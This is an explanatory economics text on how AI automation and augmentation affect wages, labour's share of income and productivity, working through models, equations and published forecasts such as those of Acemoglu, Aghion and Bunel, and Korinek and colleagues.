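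Pay gaps can widen or narrow even if AI automates nothing. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, study two models in which AI is only a tool. In one, using AI takes special expertise, and as AI improves, that expertise becomes effective on more tasks. When more people have that expertise, an improvement in AI raises output more and widens pay gaps less, so training people to use AI has both benefits.

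In their other model, AI tools change which tasks people can do with the skills they already have, and workers move to wherever pay is best. Output depends heavily on the tasks that few people can do, because they delay all the others, while pay gaps depend on how many workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks. A hospital might have plenty of staff to write up notes but too few to read scans. A tool that lets nurses read simple scans would allow it to treat more patients. Making notes easier to write would add little, and may draw still more people into work that already has enough. As AI tools improve, pay gaps can therefore move in the same direction as output at first and then in the opposite direction.

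### Steps that AI performs in a row

In most task models, firms make a separate decision about each task. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) instead treats work as a sequence of steps. A data scientist, for example, defines a question, fetches the data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. If she asks an AI system for the report and it also fetches and analyses the data, she checks only the final draft. In the paper's terms, the system has automated the fetching and analysis, because no person looks at their results, and augmented the drafting. The three steps together form an AI chain.

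Because one check covers the whole chain of steps, a firm may give AI a step that a person would do better in isolation. In an early draft of their paper, Demirer and colleagues (2025) calculate the expected time a person spends on an assisted step by dividing the time per attempt by the probability that the attempt succeeds. Suppose requesting and checking a report takes 30 minutes, and the AI gets both the analysis and the draft right 80 percent of the time. The expected time is then 30/0.8, or 37.5 minutes.

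Fetching the data takes the data scientist 20 minutes by hand. If she gave the AI only that step, she would spend 25 minutes requesting and checking each attempt. With a 90 percent success rate, she would need about 28 minutes on average, so she is better off doing it herself. But if the AI fetches the data as part of the chain, she has nothing extra to check. The chain then succeeds 72 percent of the time and takes 30/0.72, or about 42 minutes on average, compared with 57.5 minutes if she fetches the data by hand.

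The same arithmetic means that gradual improvements in AI can change a job suddenly. Having the AI fetch the data saves time only if it does so correctly more than about 65 percent of the time. An improvement from 30 to 60 percent would leave her job unchanged, but a further improvement to 70 percent would remove a whole step. An occupation that has changed slowly while AI improved could therefore still be reorganised rapidly later.

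Demirer and colleagues tested the theory with ratings of which tasks AI could do and records of which tasks people used Claude for. They found that the steps people give to AI tend to be next to each other. People use AI for fewer steps in occupations where the suitable steps are scattered, even when the proportion of suitable steps is the same. When similar steps occur in different occupations, people are also more likely to give them to AI where they give it the neighbouring steps. A language model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation, so the tests depend on how well that order matches the way people work.

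Chains of steps also make automation harder to distinguish from augmentation. The AI has automated two of the data scientist's five steps, but she still has her job and produces more reports a week. The Agglomerations essay *The Last Ten Per Cent* observes that automating a task can look like augmentation at the level of the occupation. Whether firms then want more or fewer data scientists depends on how many more reports they will buy.

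### The Turing Trap

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed to judge a machine's intelligence by whether people could tell its answers from a human's. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) argues that too much AI research has made imitating people its goal, and that this harms workers. The better machines substitute for workers, the less economic and political bargaining power workers have. If AI augments them instead, they remain indispensable and can insist on a share of the gains. Brynjolfsson also argues that augmentation creates more value because it leads to new products and abilities. Yet he writes that technologists, executives and policymakers have "excess incentives for automation rather than augmentation".

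The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied that automating one person's task can augment what many other people can do, so developers who aim to automate may still help most workers. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) illustrates this argument with Uber drivers. Satellite navigation replaced experienced taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets, which let many people without that knowledge drive for a living.

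In Autor and Thompson's slides, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by 209 percent between 2000 and 2018, while their pay fell by 5 percent relative to other occupations. The rise in employment supports the reply, but it came with lower relative pay for established drivers. Navigation tools were not the only cause, since ride-hailing apps also made it easier to find passengers. Still, as the expertise model predicts, newcomers gained access to the work and established drivers' knowledge was no longer scarce. The reply also depends on newcomers still having a task to do, and a self-driving car automates that remaining task, leaving no driver to assist.

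The claim that augmentation creates more value is also open to dispute. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, summarises a model by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs that compares AI that can only advise people with AI that can also work by itself. Advice-only AI helps the least knowledgeable most, but total output is lower. The model leaves out new products, which are the main reason Brynjolfsson expects augmentation to be worth more, and Autor calls it elegant but "profoundly reductive". Korinek and colleagues found no difference in TFP between automation and augmentation that save the same amount on existing tasks, so Brynjolfsson's claim depends on what people could do with AI that they cannot do at all today.

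His claim about incentives needs further support, because a firm that saves $300 on a contract review has the same reason to take the saving whether AI assists the lawyer or replaces her. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) suggest in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* that firms and developers might still lean towards replacement because of misaligned incentives, the tendency of research to continue along established paths, and an ideology that favours automation. Johnson told MIT Sloan that replacing people is "the path of least resistance" because it takes little imagination from managers. Tax rules may add to the bias. These reasons are plausible, but they don't establish how large the bias is.

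Acemoglu and colleagues also go beyond the contrast between replacing and assisting workers. They distinguish five kinds of technology, including one that levels expertise, much like simplification. They conclude that only the creation of new tasks is unambiguously good for workers, which excludes even technology that makes people better at their current tasks.

### What the distinction still explains

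Instead of making the lawyer faster, the AI system that costs $150 per contract review could do half of the steps by itself and leave her the other two hours of work. This would be automation, but the last column of the table of lawyers would stay the same, because each review would still take two hours of her time and cost the client $450. AI that speeds up a whole task and AI that takes over part of it have the same effect on the number of jobs in an occupation, provided the hours saved and the price are equal.

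The distinction is more useful for the labour share, but the fee matters there too. In Bessen's model and the Bank of Canada's, augmentation raises workers' hourly output at no cost, and Agrawal, McHale and Oettl leave out capital. Nobody pays for the tool in these models, so labour keeps all the income from an augmented task. If the fee is $150 of the client's $450, a third of the money goes to the system's owner, even if the lawyer works on every clause. Expensive assistance can therefore lower labour's share much as automation does.

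Records of how people use AI, such as those behind Korinek and colleagues' automation share, show whether a person stayed involved in a task. Combined with the price of the tools, these records help estimate how income will be divided between labour and capital, but they are a poor guide to which occupations will shrink or whose pay will fall. For that, Autor distinguishes automation that removes the need for expertise, as in ride-hailing, from collaboration that removes supporting tasks but still requires the expertise, as in accounting. Automation in his sense can take away much of a job's pay without eliminating the job.

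## When a falling labour share lowers wages, and when it does not

In the worked example, the average wage rose by 5.4 percent whether AI assisted workers or replaced them, because investors supplied as much capital as firms wanted at the old return. If capital becomes more expensive instead, its owners take part of the gain, and automation can leave the average wage lower than it would be without AI.

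### The factor-price frontier

Take again the basket of goods that costs $100 to produce, $60 of it in wages and $40 in payments for capital. AI saves $3.24. If firms compete, this money has to go either to workers through a higher wage or to the owners of capital through a higher rental rate. For small changes,

s_L × Δw + s_K × Δr = s_L × mda

where Δw and Δr are the log changes in the wage and the rental rate. The right-hand side is the rise in total factor productivity, here 0.6 × 0.054 = 0.0324. Economists call the combinations of wage and rental rate that a technology can support its factor-price frontier. Better technology moves the frontier outwards, but where the economy ends up on it depends on the supply of capital.

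Each 1 percent rise in the rental rate adds 40 cents to the cost of the basket, which reduces the $60 available for wages by two-thirds of a percent. In the example, a rise of about 8 percent therefore cancels the wage gain, and a larger rise lowers the wage.

The same equation applies to automation and augmentation, with or without new tasks. Automation and augmentation differ in how much capital they lead firms to want, and therefore in how far firms bid up its rental rate.

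### Why a fixed return protects the average wage

Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot arithmetic*, turn the case of a fixed return on capital into a general result about new technology. An earlier version, Caselli and Manning's *Robot Arithmetic* (2017), has a short proof for an economy with one good and one kind of worker. Leaving out materials, workers receive whatever remains of output after firms have paid for capital:

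wL = F(K, L, θ) − rK

Here θ is the state of technology and F is the output that firms can produce with it. When θ improves, the same workers and machines produce more. Firms also install more machines, but they stop at the point where the last machine adds just its own rental cost to output. The extra machines therefore pay for themselves and take nothing from workers. What is left is

L × rise in w = direct gain in output − K × rise in r

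With r fixed, the last term is zero and the wage must rise, no matter how many tasks machines have taken over. Dividing the equation by output gives the factor-price frontier.

The proof depends on constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. This rules out any scarce input other than labour. If robots needed a rare mineral, for example, the owners of the mineral could take the gain. The proof also depends on competition, although it still holds with mark-ups over cost if they stay constant. It compares economies that have finished adjusting, so it does not cover the years of adjustment.

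With several goods, the average wage rises if investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. A machine that costs $100 and rents for $11.50 a year will rent for $12.65 if its price rises by 10 percent and investors still earn the same percentage return. In the example, the higher rent would be enough to cancel the wage gain. Caselli and Manning cite evidence that investment goods have been getting cheaper relative to consumer goods.

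### What happens when capital is scarce

Korinek and colleagues let the rental rate rise with the demand for capital. Call the elasticity of capital supply φ. With an elasticity of 3, the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rental rate. To a first approximation,

Δr = [mda + ((1 − n) − (1 − σ)a) × ψmd/s_K] ÷ (φ + σ/s_L)

The square bracket is the extra capital that firms would want at the old rental rate. The term mda is the part that a more productive economy needs anyway. The rest is the capital needed for tasks that machines take over, less the capital that new tasks and cheaper automated work make unnecessary. The divisor measures how much a higher rental rate closes the gap between the capital firms want and the capital available, by attracting more capital and discouraging its use.

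In the example, pure augmentation raises the demand for capital by about 5 log points and pure automation raises it by about 29. At a capital supply elasticity of 3, the rental rate rises by 1.4 percent with augmentation and 7.5 percent with automation. The table gives the resulting changes in the average wage, in log points, assuming no new tasks.

| Elasticity of capital supply | Pure augmentation | Even split | Pure automation |
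|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | +5.4 | +5.4 | +5.4 |
| 3 | +4.5 | +2.4 | +0.4 |
| 1 | +3.4 | −0.8 | −5.0 |

Labour's share is a poor guide to these differences in wages. Under pure automation it ends at about 55 percent with unlimited capital, 53 percent with an elasticity of 3, and 52 percent with an elasticity of 1. The share varies by only three points across these cases, while the wage varies by more than ten. In the last case, pay falls even though output per worker rises by more than 9 percent.

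These approximations somewhat overstate wages because they weight the higher rental rate by capital's original 40 percent share of costs, and automation raises that share. Under the exact equations, pure automation leaves the wage about 1 percent below its path without AI at an elasticity of 3, and about 8 percent below it at an elasticity of 1.

### The threshold

The wage rises if the cost saving, mda, is larger than (s_K/s_L)Δr. Substituting the expression for Δr and dividing by mda gives the condition

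φ > (1/s_L) × [s_K − σ + ψ((1 − n)/a − (1 − σ))]

The amount of work that AI performs, md, has dropped out, so to a first approximation more AI makes a wage change larger but does not alter its direction. The important term, (1 − n)/a, is the work that labour loses, net of new tasks, divided by the saving on each task. So-so automation saves little on each task, which makes this term large, so wages rise only if the supply of capital is very elastic.

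| How firms use AI | Threshold from the formula | Threshold from the exact equations |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Pure automation | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Pure automation, half as many new tasks as automated ones | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Pure automation, saving of only 0.05 | 32 | 38 |

Pure augmentation has no such threshold in the example. It raises the wage even if the capital stock cannot grow, because σ is above capital's share of 0.4. If σ were below 0.4, tasks would be stronger complements and assisted workers would need more capital to work with, so augmentation could also lower the average wage when capital is fixed.

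The last row of the table overstates the danger, because firms would not automate that much. A firm keeps using a machine for a task only while the rental rate has risen, relative to the wage, by less than the original saving. Suppose machines took over 12 percent of labour's work with a saving of 0.05 and a supply elasticity of 3. The formulas give a rental rate about 8 percent higher and a wage almost 5 percent lower. A machine that was 5 percent cheaper than a worker would now be more expensive, so firms would return some of the work to workers. They would end up automating around 5 percent of labour's work, and the wage would be a little under 2 percent lower.

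### How easily capital expands in practice

Nobody has measured the supply elasticity for AI. Korinek and colleagues use 3, half the long-run value in an earlier model of household wealth. They note that much of the evidence points to a less elastic supply than that model assumes, and that the model's economy takes decades to adjust. Even 3 is high over a few years, because it implies that a one-percentage-point rise in the net return increases the capital stock by about 26 percent, which is more than five years of saving at historical rates would add.

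They favour a fairly high value because automated office work mostly needs computing equipment, which investors can finance from anywhere in the world and build in a year or two. But this equipment also goes out of date quickly. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* points out that investors therefore need a return that covers the equipment's loss of value and also rewards them for waiting.

Longer lives may make capital more plentiful. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models a closed economy in which AI raises returns on capital by increasing demand for it, while people who expect a longer retirement save more, which lowers returns.

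Fast growth could raise the return on capital. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so they need a higher return to do so. Caselli and Manning see no clear reason for new technology to raise the interest rate, but they compare economies that are no longer growing. Korinek and colleagues also leave out the link between growth and saving, but acknowledge that it could raise the return on capital substantially. The assumption of a fixed return is therefore least safe when AI changes the economy fastest.

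The elasticity of 3 in this example lies between the table's two thresholds for pure automation, so wages could rise or fall. Some augmentation, new tasks or larger savings would make wages more likely to rise. At this elasticity, the average wage rises in all three of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios.

### Is there a labour share that is best for wages?

Autor and Kausik approach the problem from the other direction. They ask what labour share would make the wage as high as possible. With constant returns to scale, output per hour depends only on technology, capital per hour (k) and, in their set-up, the labour share itself. The wage is then

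w = s_L × y(k, s_L)

A fall in labour's share lowers the wage directly, but the automation that causes it can also raise the wage by increasing output per hour. The two effects balance at the share that maximises the wage, where a 1 percent fall in the share comes with a 1 percent rise in output per hour. Autor and Kausik prove that, for a given technology, this wage-maximising share depends only on capital per hour. When the actual share is above it, more automation raises wages.

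To find out which side of the maximum real economies are on, they fitted a CES production function to data from the United States, Japan and ten European countries. They estimate that the labour share is above the level that maximises wages in all twelve, and that a fall in the share would raise wages least in Italy and most in Denmark. For the United States, which has the longest data, a 1 percent fall in the share (from 60 to 59.4 percent, say) raises the wage by an estimated 2.40 percent. They calculate that the falling share contributed 15.7 percent of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019. In the other countries the share rose slightly from 1995, and they estimate that this reduced wage growth by about 6 percent.

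The wage can rise by 2.4 percent while the labour share falls by 1 percent only if output per hour rises by about 3.4 percent. Yet Autor and Kausik hold capital per hour and TFP fixed. Under the usual definition of TFP, that also fixes output per hour, so a 1 percent smaller share means a 1 percent lower wage. The additional output must come from how their production function separates TFP from the labour share, and that separation depends on the unit in which they measure capital.

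The Cobb–Douglas case shows the problem most simply, and it is close to their US estimate, an elasticity between capital and labour of 0.92. Output per hour is then A × k^(1−s_L), and a 1 percent rise in the labour share changes the wage by

1 − s_L × ln k

percent. Suppose the labour share is 60 percent and there is $200 of capital for each hour of work. Measured in dollars, k is 200 and the expression equals −2.2, so a falling share raises wages. Measured in thousands of dollars, k is 0.2 and the expression equals +2.0, so a falling share lowers them. The economy is the same in both calculations. Reducing labour's exponent while holding A fixed increases output if k happens to be a number above one and reduces it if k is below one.

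Cantore and Levine (2012) explain that the "share" parameters in CES functions depend on the choice of units, so nobody can estimate them without making that choice explicit. The standard remedy is to measure every variable relative to a reference point, such as its value in a base year. At the reference point, k equals one and ln k is zero, so a 1 percent fall in the share lowers the wage by 1 percent. Autor and Kausik convert yen, pounds and kronor into euros, which puts those countries on a common scale, but the scale itself is still arbitrary.

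This objection does not refute the theorem, which establishes only that a wage-maximising labour share exists under certain conditions and depends on capital per hour. But the estimates do not show whether the twelve countries are above or below that share, and the figure of 15.7 percent has the same weakness. To find out, researchers would need to know how much output automation adds with a given amount of capital, which depends on the saving on each task.

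### When market power lowers the share

So far labour's share has fallen because machines took over tasks. It can also fall because firms face less competition and raise their profit margins. Owners then receive a pure profit in addition to the rental on their capital, and that profit comes out of the same output as wages and the rental.

Suppose AI saves $3.24 on the $100 basket and the rental rate does not change, but weaker competition lets firms keep 5 percent of income as profit. The saving covers $3.24 of that $5, and the remaining $1.76 comes out of wages. Wages fall by about 3 percent, compared with about 8 percent without AI. Someone who saw only labour's share could not distinguish this case from automation alone, which would have raised wages if the rental rate stayed fixed.

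Autor and Kausik make an exception for market power and failures of competition policy. If either lowers labour's share, they expect wages to fall directly, with no offsetting gain from more productive capital. Caselli and Manning's result fails for the same reason if new technology raises mark-ups. The effect of the past decline in labour's share on pay therefore depends on how much of the decline came from each cause.

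### How far the share can fall

Whatever the cause, the identity between the wage, the labour share and output per worker tells us how much growth would make up for a given fall in the share. Tabarrok (2026), in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, assumes that GDP per person would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, with labour receiving 60 percent. If AI raises growth to a rate g for T years, labour's total income matches its path without AI when the share is

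60% × [1.02/(1 + g)]^T

At 5 percent growth, GDP after ten years is 34 percent larger than it would have been, so labour's share can fall to about 45 percent without reducing total labour income. The same formula gives the other break-even shares in the table.

| Growth per year with AI | Break-even share after 2 years | Break-even share after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 58.8% | 54.4% |
| 5% | 56.6% | 44.9% |
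| 10% | 51.6% | 28.2% |

The first column matters because displacement can come before most of the growth. At 5 percent growth, a share that fell immediately to 50 percent would leave workers worse off for several years, even if they were better off by the tenth year.

Tabarrok also compares a pessimistic case based on Acemoglu's work with one based on the forecasts of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In the Acemoglu case, growth rises only to 2.1 percent and labour's share falls to 56.6 percent, so labour as a whole would need a transfer of 2.7 percent of GDP to be no worse off. In the Amodei case, growth reaches 10 percent but labour's share falls to 22.9 percent, and the transfer needed is 5.3 percent of GDP. The share falls about eleven times as far in the Amodei case, but the transfer is only about twice as large relative to GDP.

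Tabarrok chooses growth and labour's share separately, so this arithmetic does not show which combinations are likely. In the model with scarce capital, the two move together. With pure automation and a supply elasticity of 1, output rises enough that labour's share could fall to about 54.6 percent without lowering wages. It falls further, to about 52 percent, because the shortage of capital both limits growth and increases capital's share.

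### What an average hides

Labour's total income can stay stable even when some workers gain or lose a lot. In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, labour's total income in 2030 is almost the same as without AI, but office and professional workers together earn 31 percent less and everyone else earns correspondingly more. Restoring the losers' income would take about 9 percent of GDP. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, replies that much of the adjustment can happen without anyone retraining, as accountants retire and young people choose nursing over accounting, but he concedes that this would not help much by 2030.

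Caselli and Manning's results have a similar limit. In the 2017 version, they prove that with a fixed return on capital, at least one type of worker must gain, but most of the others could still lose. All workers gain if people can move between occupations so freely that relative wages never change. That assumption is reasonable for students choosing a career, but much less so for a lawyer in her fifties.

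Average wages also leave out what people earn from capital. Under pure automation with a supply elasticity of 1, the wage falls by 5 percent while the rental rate of capital rises by almost 16 percent. A household that earns only wages loses 5 percent of its income, but one that already gets about a quarter of its income from capital roughly breaks even.

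## How large the gain in output could be

The worked example assumed that AI performed 12 percent of labour's work and cut the cost of that work by 36 percent. Economists who forecast AI's effect on output disagree widely about these two figures, but most use the same formula.

### Hulten's theorem

Suppose a task accounts for $2 of the cost of a $100 basket of goods, and AI makes the task 10 percent cheaper. The basket then costs 20 cents less, a productivity gain of 0.2 percent. In 1978 Charles Hulten proved that the same calculation works for a whole economy, no matter how its industries depend on one another. When an activity improves a little, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by the size of the improvement multiplied by the ratio of spending on that activity to GDP.

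Firms also respond to such an improvement by moving staff between jobs and buying more of what has become cheaper. We can ignore these responses when the improvement is small. In an efficient economy the last hour of work is worth the same everywhere, so moving an hour from one job to another gains almost nothing.

Applied to AI, the theorem gives

TFP gain ≈ share of tasks affected × share of those on which AI is used × cost saving × labour's weight

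Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of labour's work that AI performs. The calculation also includes labour's weight because wages are only part of what goods cost. In the worked example, the gain is 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.032, or about 3 percent.

The formula gives the same result whether AI replaces workers or assists them. Output also depends on how much capital the economy uses, so output per worker rises by the TFP gain plus capital's share of income times the growth of capital per worker. The calculation below applies this to the example, assuming a fixed return on capital and measuring growth in log points.

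| How firms use AI | TFP gain | Added by extra capital | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure augmentation | 3.2 | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| Pure automation | 3.2 | 11.5 | 14.7 |

If the capital stock could not grow, output would rise by 3.2 log points in both cases. Forecasts of TFP, labour productivity and GDP are therefore hard to compare directly. Roughly, if capital grows only as fast as output, labour productivity rises by the TFP gain divided by labour's share. A TFP gain of 0.6 percent then raises output per worker by about 1 percent, and automation adds to that.

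### Two forecasts from 2024

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, Acemoglu (2025) estimated that AI would raise TFP by at most about 0.66 percent over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into his formula and got 6.8 percent, or about 0.7 percentage points a year.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected | 20% | 60% |
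| Share of those on which AI is used | 23% | 50% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's weight | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Acemoglu estimated the share of tasks affected using ratings of which tasks language models could speed up considerably. Aghion and Bunel preferred a study that rates the abilities each occupation needs, and its figure is much higher. That figure is a share of tasks rather than of GDP, but Aghion and Bunel assume the two are similar.

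The 23 percent figure comes from research on computer vision, and is the share of tasks AI could do in which it would have paid for itself at the costs of the time. Using that figure for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel assume that the cost of computing falls by 22 percent a year. At that rate, the share would be about 50 percent after a decade, according to the same research. If costs halved every year, it would be about 80 percent.

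To estimate the cost saving, Acemoglu averaged a 14 percent gain among customer-service staff and a 40 percent gain on writing tasks. Aghion and Bunel also included an experiment that found a 56 percent gain among programmers, which Acemoglu had left out because the programming task was so narrow.

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, from the MIT Stone Center, compares Acemoglu's inputs with larger ones. Replacing his inputs one at a time shows how much each contributes to the gap between the estimates. If AI affects 60 percent of tasks, his estimate rises from 0.66 to 2.0 percent. Using AI on half of those tasks raises it to 4.3 percent, the larger cost saving to 6.4 percent, and the larger weight on labour to 6.8 percent. The first two inputs differ by factors of 3.0 and 2.2, and the other two by 1.5 and 1.07. Most of the tenfold gap therefore comes from assumptions about how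 much work AI will do, and much less from the size of the cost saving.

Because the inputs are multiplied together, moderate disagreements about each one produce a very wide range of estimates. Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 percentage points a year using the lowest published value for every input, and 1.24 using the highest.

Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect from past technological revolutions. Labour productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8 to 3.1 percent a year when factories adopted electricity, and in the United States from 1.4 to 2.2 percent during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. If AI did as much, it would add 1.3 points a year by the first comparison or 0.8 by the second. Their task-based estimate of 0.68 points is for TFP, and converts to roughly 1.1 points of labour productivity, which lies between the two historical figures. Growth fell back afterwards in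 both cases, and they expect the boost from AI adoption to be temporary too.

### The same inputs in 2026

More than two years later, these inputs can be compared with measurements, although the measurements describe what people do with AI now, not what they will do with it in 2034.

Korinek and colleagues' estimate that AI affected 14 percent of labour's tasks in mid-2026 is conservative, because it uses data from late 2025, gives assistance half weight and leaves out tasks on which people rarely use AI. A figure of 20 percent for the share of tasks AI could affect within a decade now looks too low. It is still unclear whether 60 percent is right, because usage data don't cover tasks that AI could do but that nobody has yet asked it to do.

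Adoption within those tasks is much further behind. In late 2025 about 18 percent of US firms, accounting for 32 percent of employment, used AI. Most of them used it for only a few tasks and only some of the time, so Korinek and colleagues put actual use at about 10 percent of instances. That is below both forecasts, as we would expect this early. However, the assumption behind Acemoglu's 23 percent was clearly wrong. Lennox and Dixon (2026), in *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, cite an estimate that better algorithms alone have cut the cost of running models to about a third each year, a far faster fall than even Aghion and Bunel's 22 percent.

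The cost saving has changed least. The estimate for mid-2026 is 0.30 to 0.45 log points, or 26 to 36 percent. The lower end is close to Acemoglu's 27 percent, and the upper end is a little below Aghion and Bunel's 40 percent.

Multiplying the mid-2026 estimates gives a TFP gain of 0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.25 percent at the lower saving and 0.38 percent at the higher one. If the estimates are right, AI has already raised TFP by around half of what Acemoglu expected over ten years. This gain is calculated from the formula, and no one has observed it in the productivity statistics.

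Acemoglu's first two inputs imply that AI will perform 4.6 percent of labour's work after ten years, and Aghion and Bunel's imply 30 percent. AI's share in mid-2026 is 1.4 percent. If it kept growing by the same amount each year as it has since late 2022, it would reach about 4.5 percent by 2034, close to Acemoglu's figure. But new technologies usually spread slowly at first and then faster, and AI is still near the start, so his forecast looks more like a cautious central case than a maximum. For Aghion and Bunel's forecast to be right, AI's share would have to increase twentyfold in eight years.

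Acemoglu also argues, independently of these numbers, that AI does best on tasks where someone can check the result objectively, and worse where success depends on context and judgement (summarised in Fruits and Stout, 2026, *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*). If so, the tasks that firms hand over to AI later will save less than the early ones.

### Other forecasts

Researchers at the OECD also took into account different speeds of adoption and the links between industries. *Miracle or Myth?* estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. A later brief, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, puts the gain in annual labour productivity growth at 0.4 to 1.3 points for countries such as the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 points for Italy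 and Japan. The estimates for Italy and Japan are lower because finance, information technology and similar services make up less of their economies, and their firms are likely to adopt AI more slowly.

The estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, is closer to Acemoglu's. According to Fruits and Stout, the group assumes that AI can affect about 10 percent of GDP at first and 15 percent after two decades, and that savings on labour start at 25 percent and may reach 40 percent. The table in Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026) gives the gain as 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3 percent by 2055.

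### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues choose three sets of inputs, assign no probabilities to them, and work out what each would mean by the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use within those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of labour's work that AI performs | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Gain per task (log points) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
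| Share of AI's work that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the final year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

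The economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI. In the modest scenario, AI adds less to output by 2030 than one year of ordinary growth would. In the substantial scenario, growth in the final year is faster than the 4.7 percent the United States reached in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom. If growth continued at the extreme scenario's final-year rate, income per person would double every five years, compared with every 35 years in the United States over the past century.

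Most of the range again comes from multiplying the inputs together. From the modest to the extreme scenario, the first two inputs and the gain per task each rise by a factor of 2.5 to 3, but their product is 20 times as large, and so is the gain in GDP. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of labour's work, as in Aghion and Bunel's forecast, but about four years sooner and with a saving of 55 percent instead of 40.

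GDP rises more than twice as much as TFP in every scenario because firms need a great deal of extra capital for the tasks they automate. In the extreme scenario, higher unemployment offsets part of the gain. The size of the gain also depends on how much capital firms can get, which is uncertain. If the elasticity of capital supply is 1 instead of 3, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 percent higher, and with unlimited capital it is 43 percent higher.

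Labour's share falls by nearly 4 percentage points in the substantial scenario, almost as much as the US share fell in the four decades after 1980. In the extreme scenario it falls by 15 points, which almost exactly cancels the effect of GDP growth on workers' total income. Nearly all the gain therefore goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher.

All three scenarios start from the same figures for mid-2026 and hardly diverge before the end of 2027, so we cannot use data from 2026 to determine which one is closest. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and ran their answers through the model. In the median result, GDP was 8.6 percent higher in 2030, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of results ranged from 3 to 19 percent. These results reflect what the public expects and are little help in judging what AI will do.

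### Why faster research adds little by 2030

AI could also speed up research, producing new ideas that raise productivity across the economy. But even in the extreme scenario, faster research makes the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent larger by 2030.

The first reason is that the effect works through the growth rate of TFP. In the model, research gets the same share of GDP with or without AI, so if AI raises GDP by 5 percent, research spending also rises by 5 percent. New ideas then arrive about 5 percent faster. But ideas normally add only about 1 percent a year to TFP, so TFP growth rises from 1 percent to 1.05 percent a year.

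Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. In the extreme scenario, research spending ends up 28 log points higher. If it stayed there, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent larger than otherwise, but most of that gain would take decades.

These results depend heavily on how the model treats research. In the model, researchers buy the same mix of goods as everyone else, so AI helps them only as much as it helps the economy on average. A field that works mostly on computers would surely gain more. Research in the model also does not improve AI. Korinek and colleagues instead include any improvement in AI in the gain per task, which they choose in advance. Their model therefore cannot produce the runaway growth that some other models allow, and they describe its research effects as probably a lower bound.

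The model leaves out robots as well, which is the main reason it stops in 2030. It does not include recessions, financial crises, or the further layoffs that can follow when laid-off workers spend less. It also leaves out the value of what people do with AI at home, most of which GDP does not count.

### When output rises faster than consumption

Lennox and Dixon model the Australian economy once firms have fully adopted generative AI, which they expect in about two decades. Their computable general equilibrium model solves for all prices and quantities in many linked markets at once, and covers 45 industries and 97 occupations. Within each occupation, some tasks gain a lot from AI and others little. For each task, firms choose whichever is cheapest of a worker alone, a worker with AI, or a machine with AI.

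GDP ends up 29.8 percent higher than without generative AI, but household consumption rises by only 16.2 percent because a larger share of GDP goes to investment. Better technology directly accounts for 10.1 points of the GDP gain, and additional capital accounts for the other 19.7. Building that capital and replacing it as it wears out raises investment from 34.5 to 40.7 percent of GDP.

As a rough calculation, an economy that produces 100 and invests 34.5 has 65.5 left for other uses. If it then produces 129.8 and invests 40.7 percent of that, it has 77 left, so output rises by 29.8 percent but the amount left for other uses rises by only 17.5 percent. The model's figure is slightly lower than 17.5 percent because Australia imports much of the new equipment and has to accept lower export prices to sell enough to pay for it.

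A GDP forecast can overstate how much better off people will be, especially if the growth comes from automation. The 29.8 percent figure also looks less extraordinary beside forecasts of total factor productivity, because technology contributes 10.1 of those points over twenty years. That is about half a point a year, less than Aghion and Bunel expected.

Labour's share of income falls from 60.0 to 52.4 percent, even though machines take over only 9.1 percent of the tasks that people did before. Workers use AI on another 46.7 percent of those tasks. New buildings, vehicles and other such capital contribute twice as much to GDP growth as the equipment that replaces workers in newly automated tasks.

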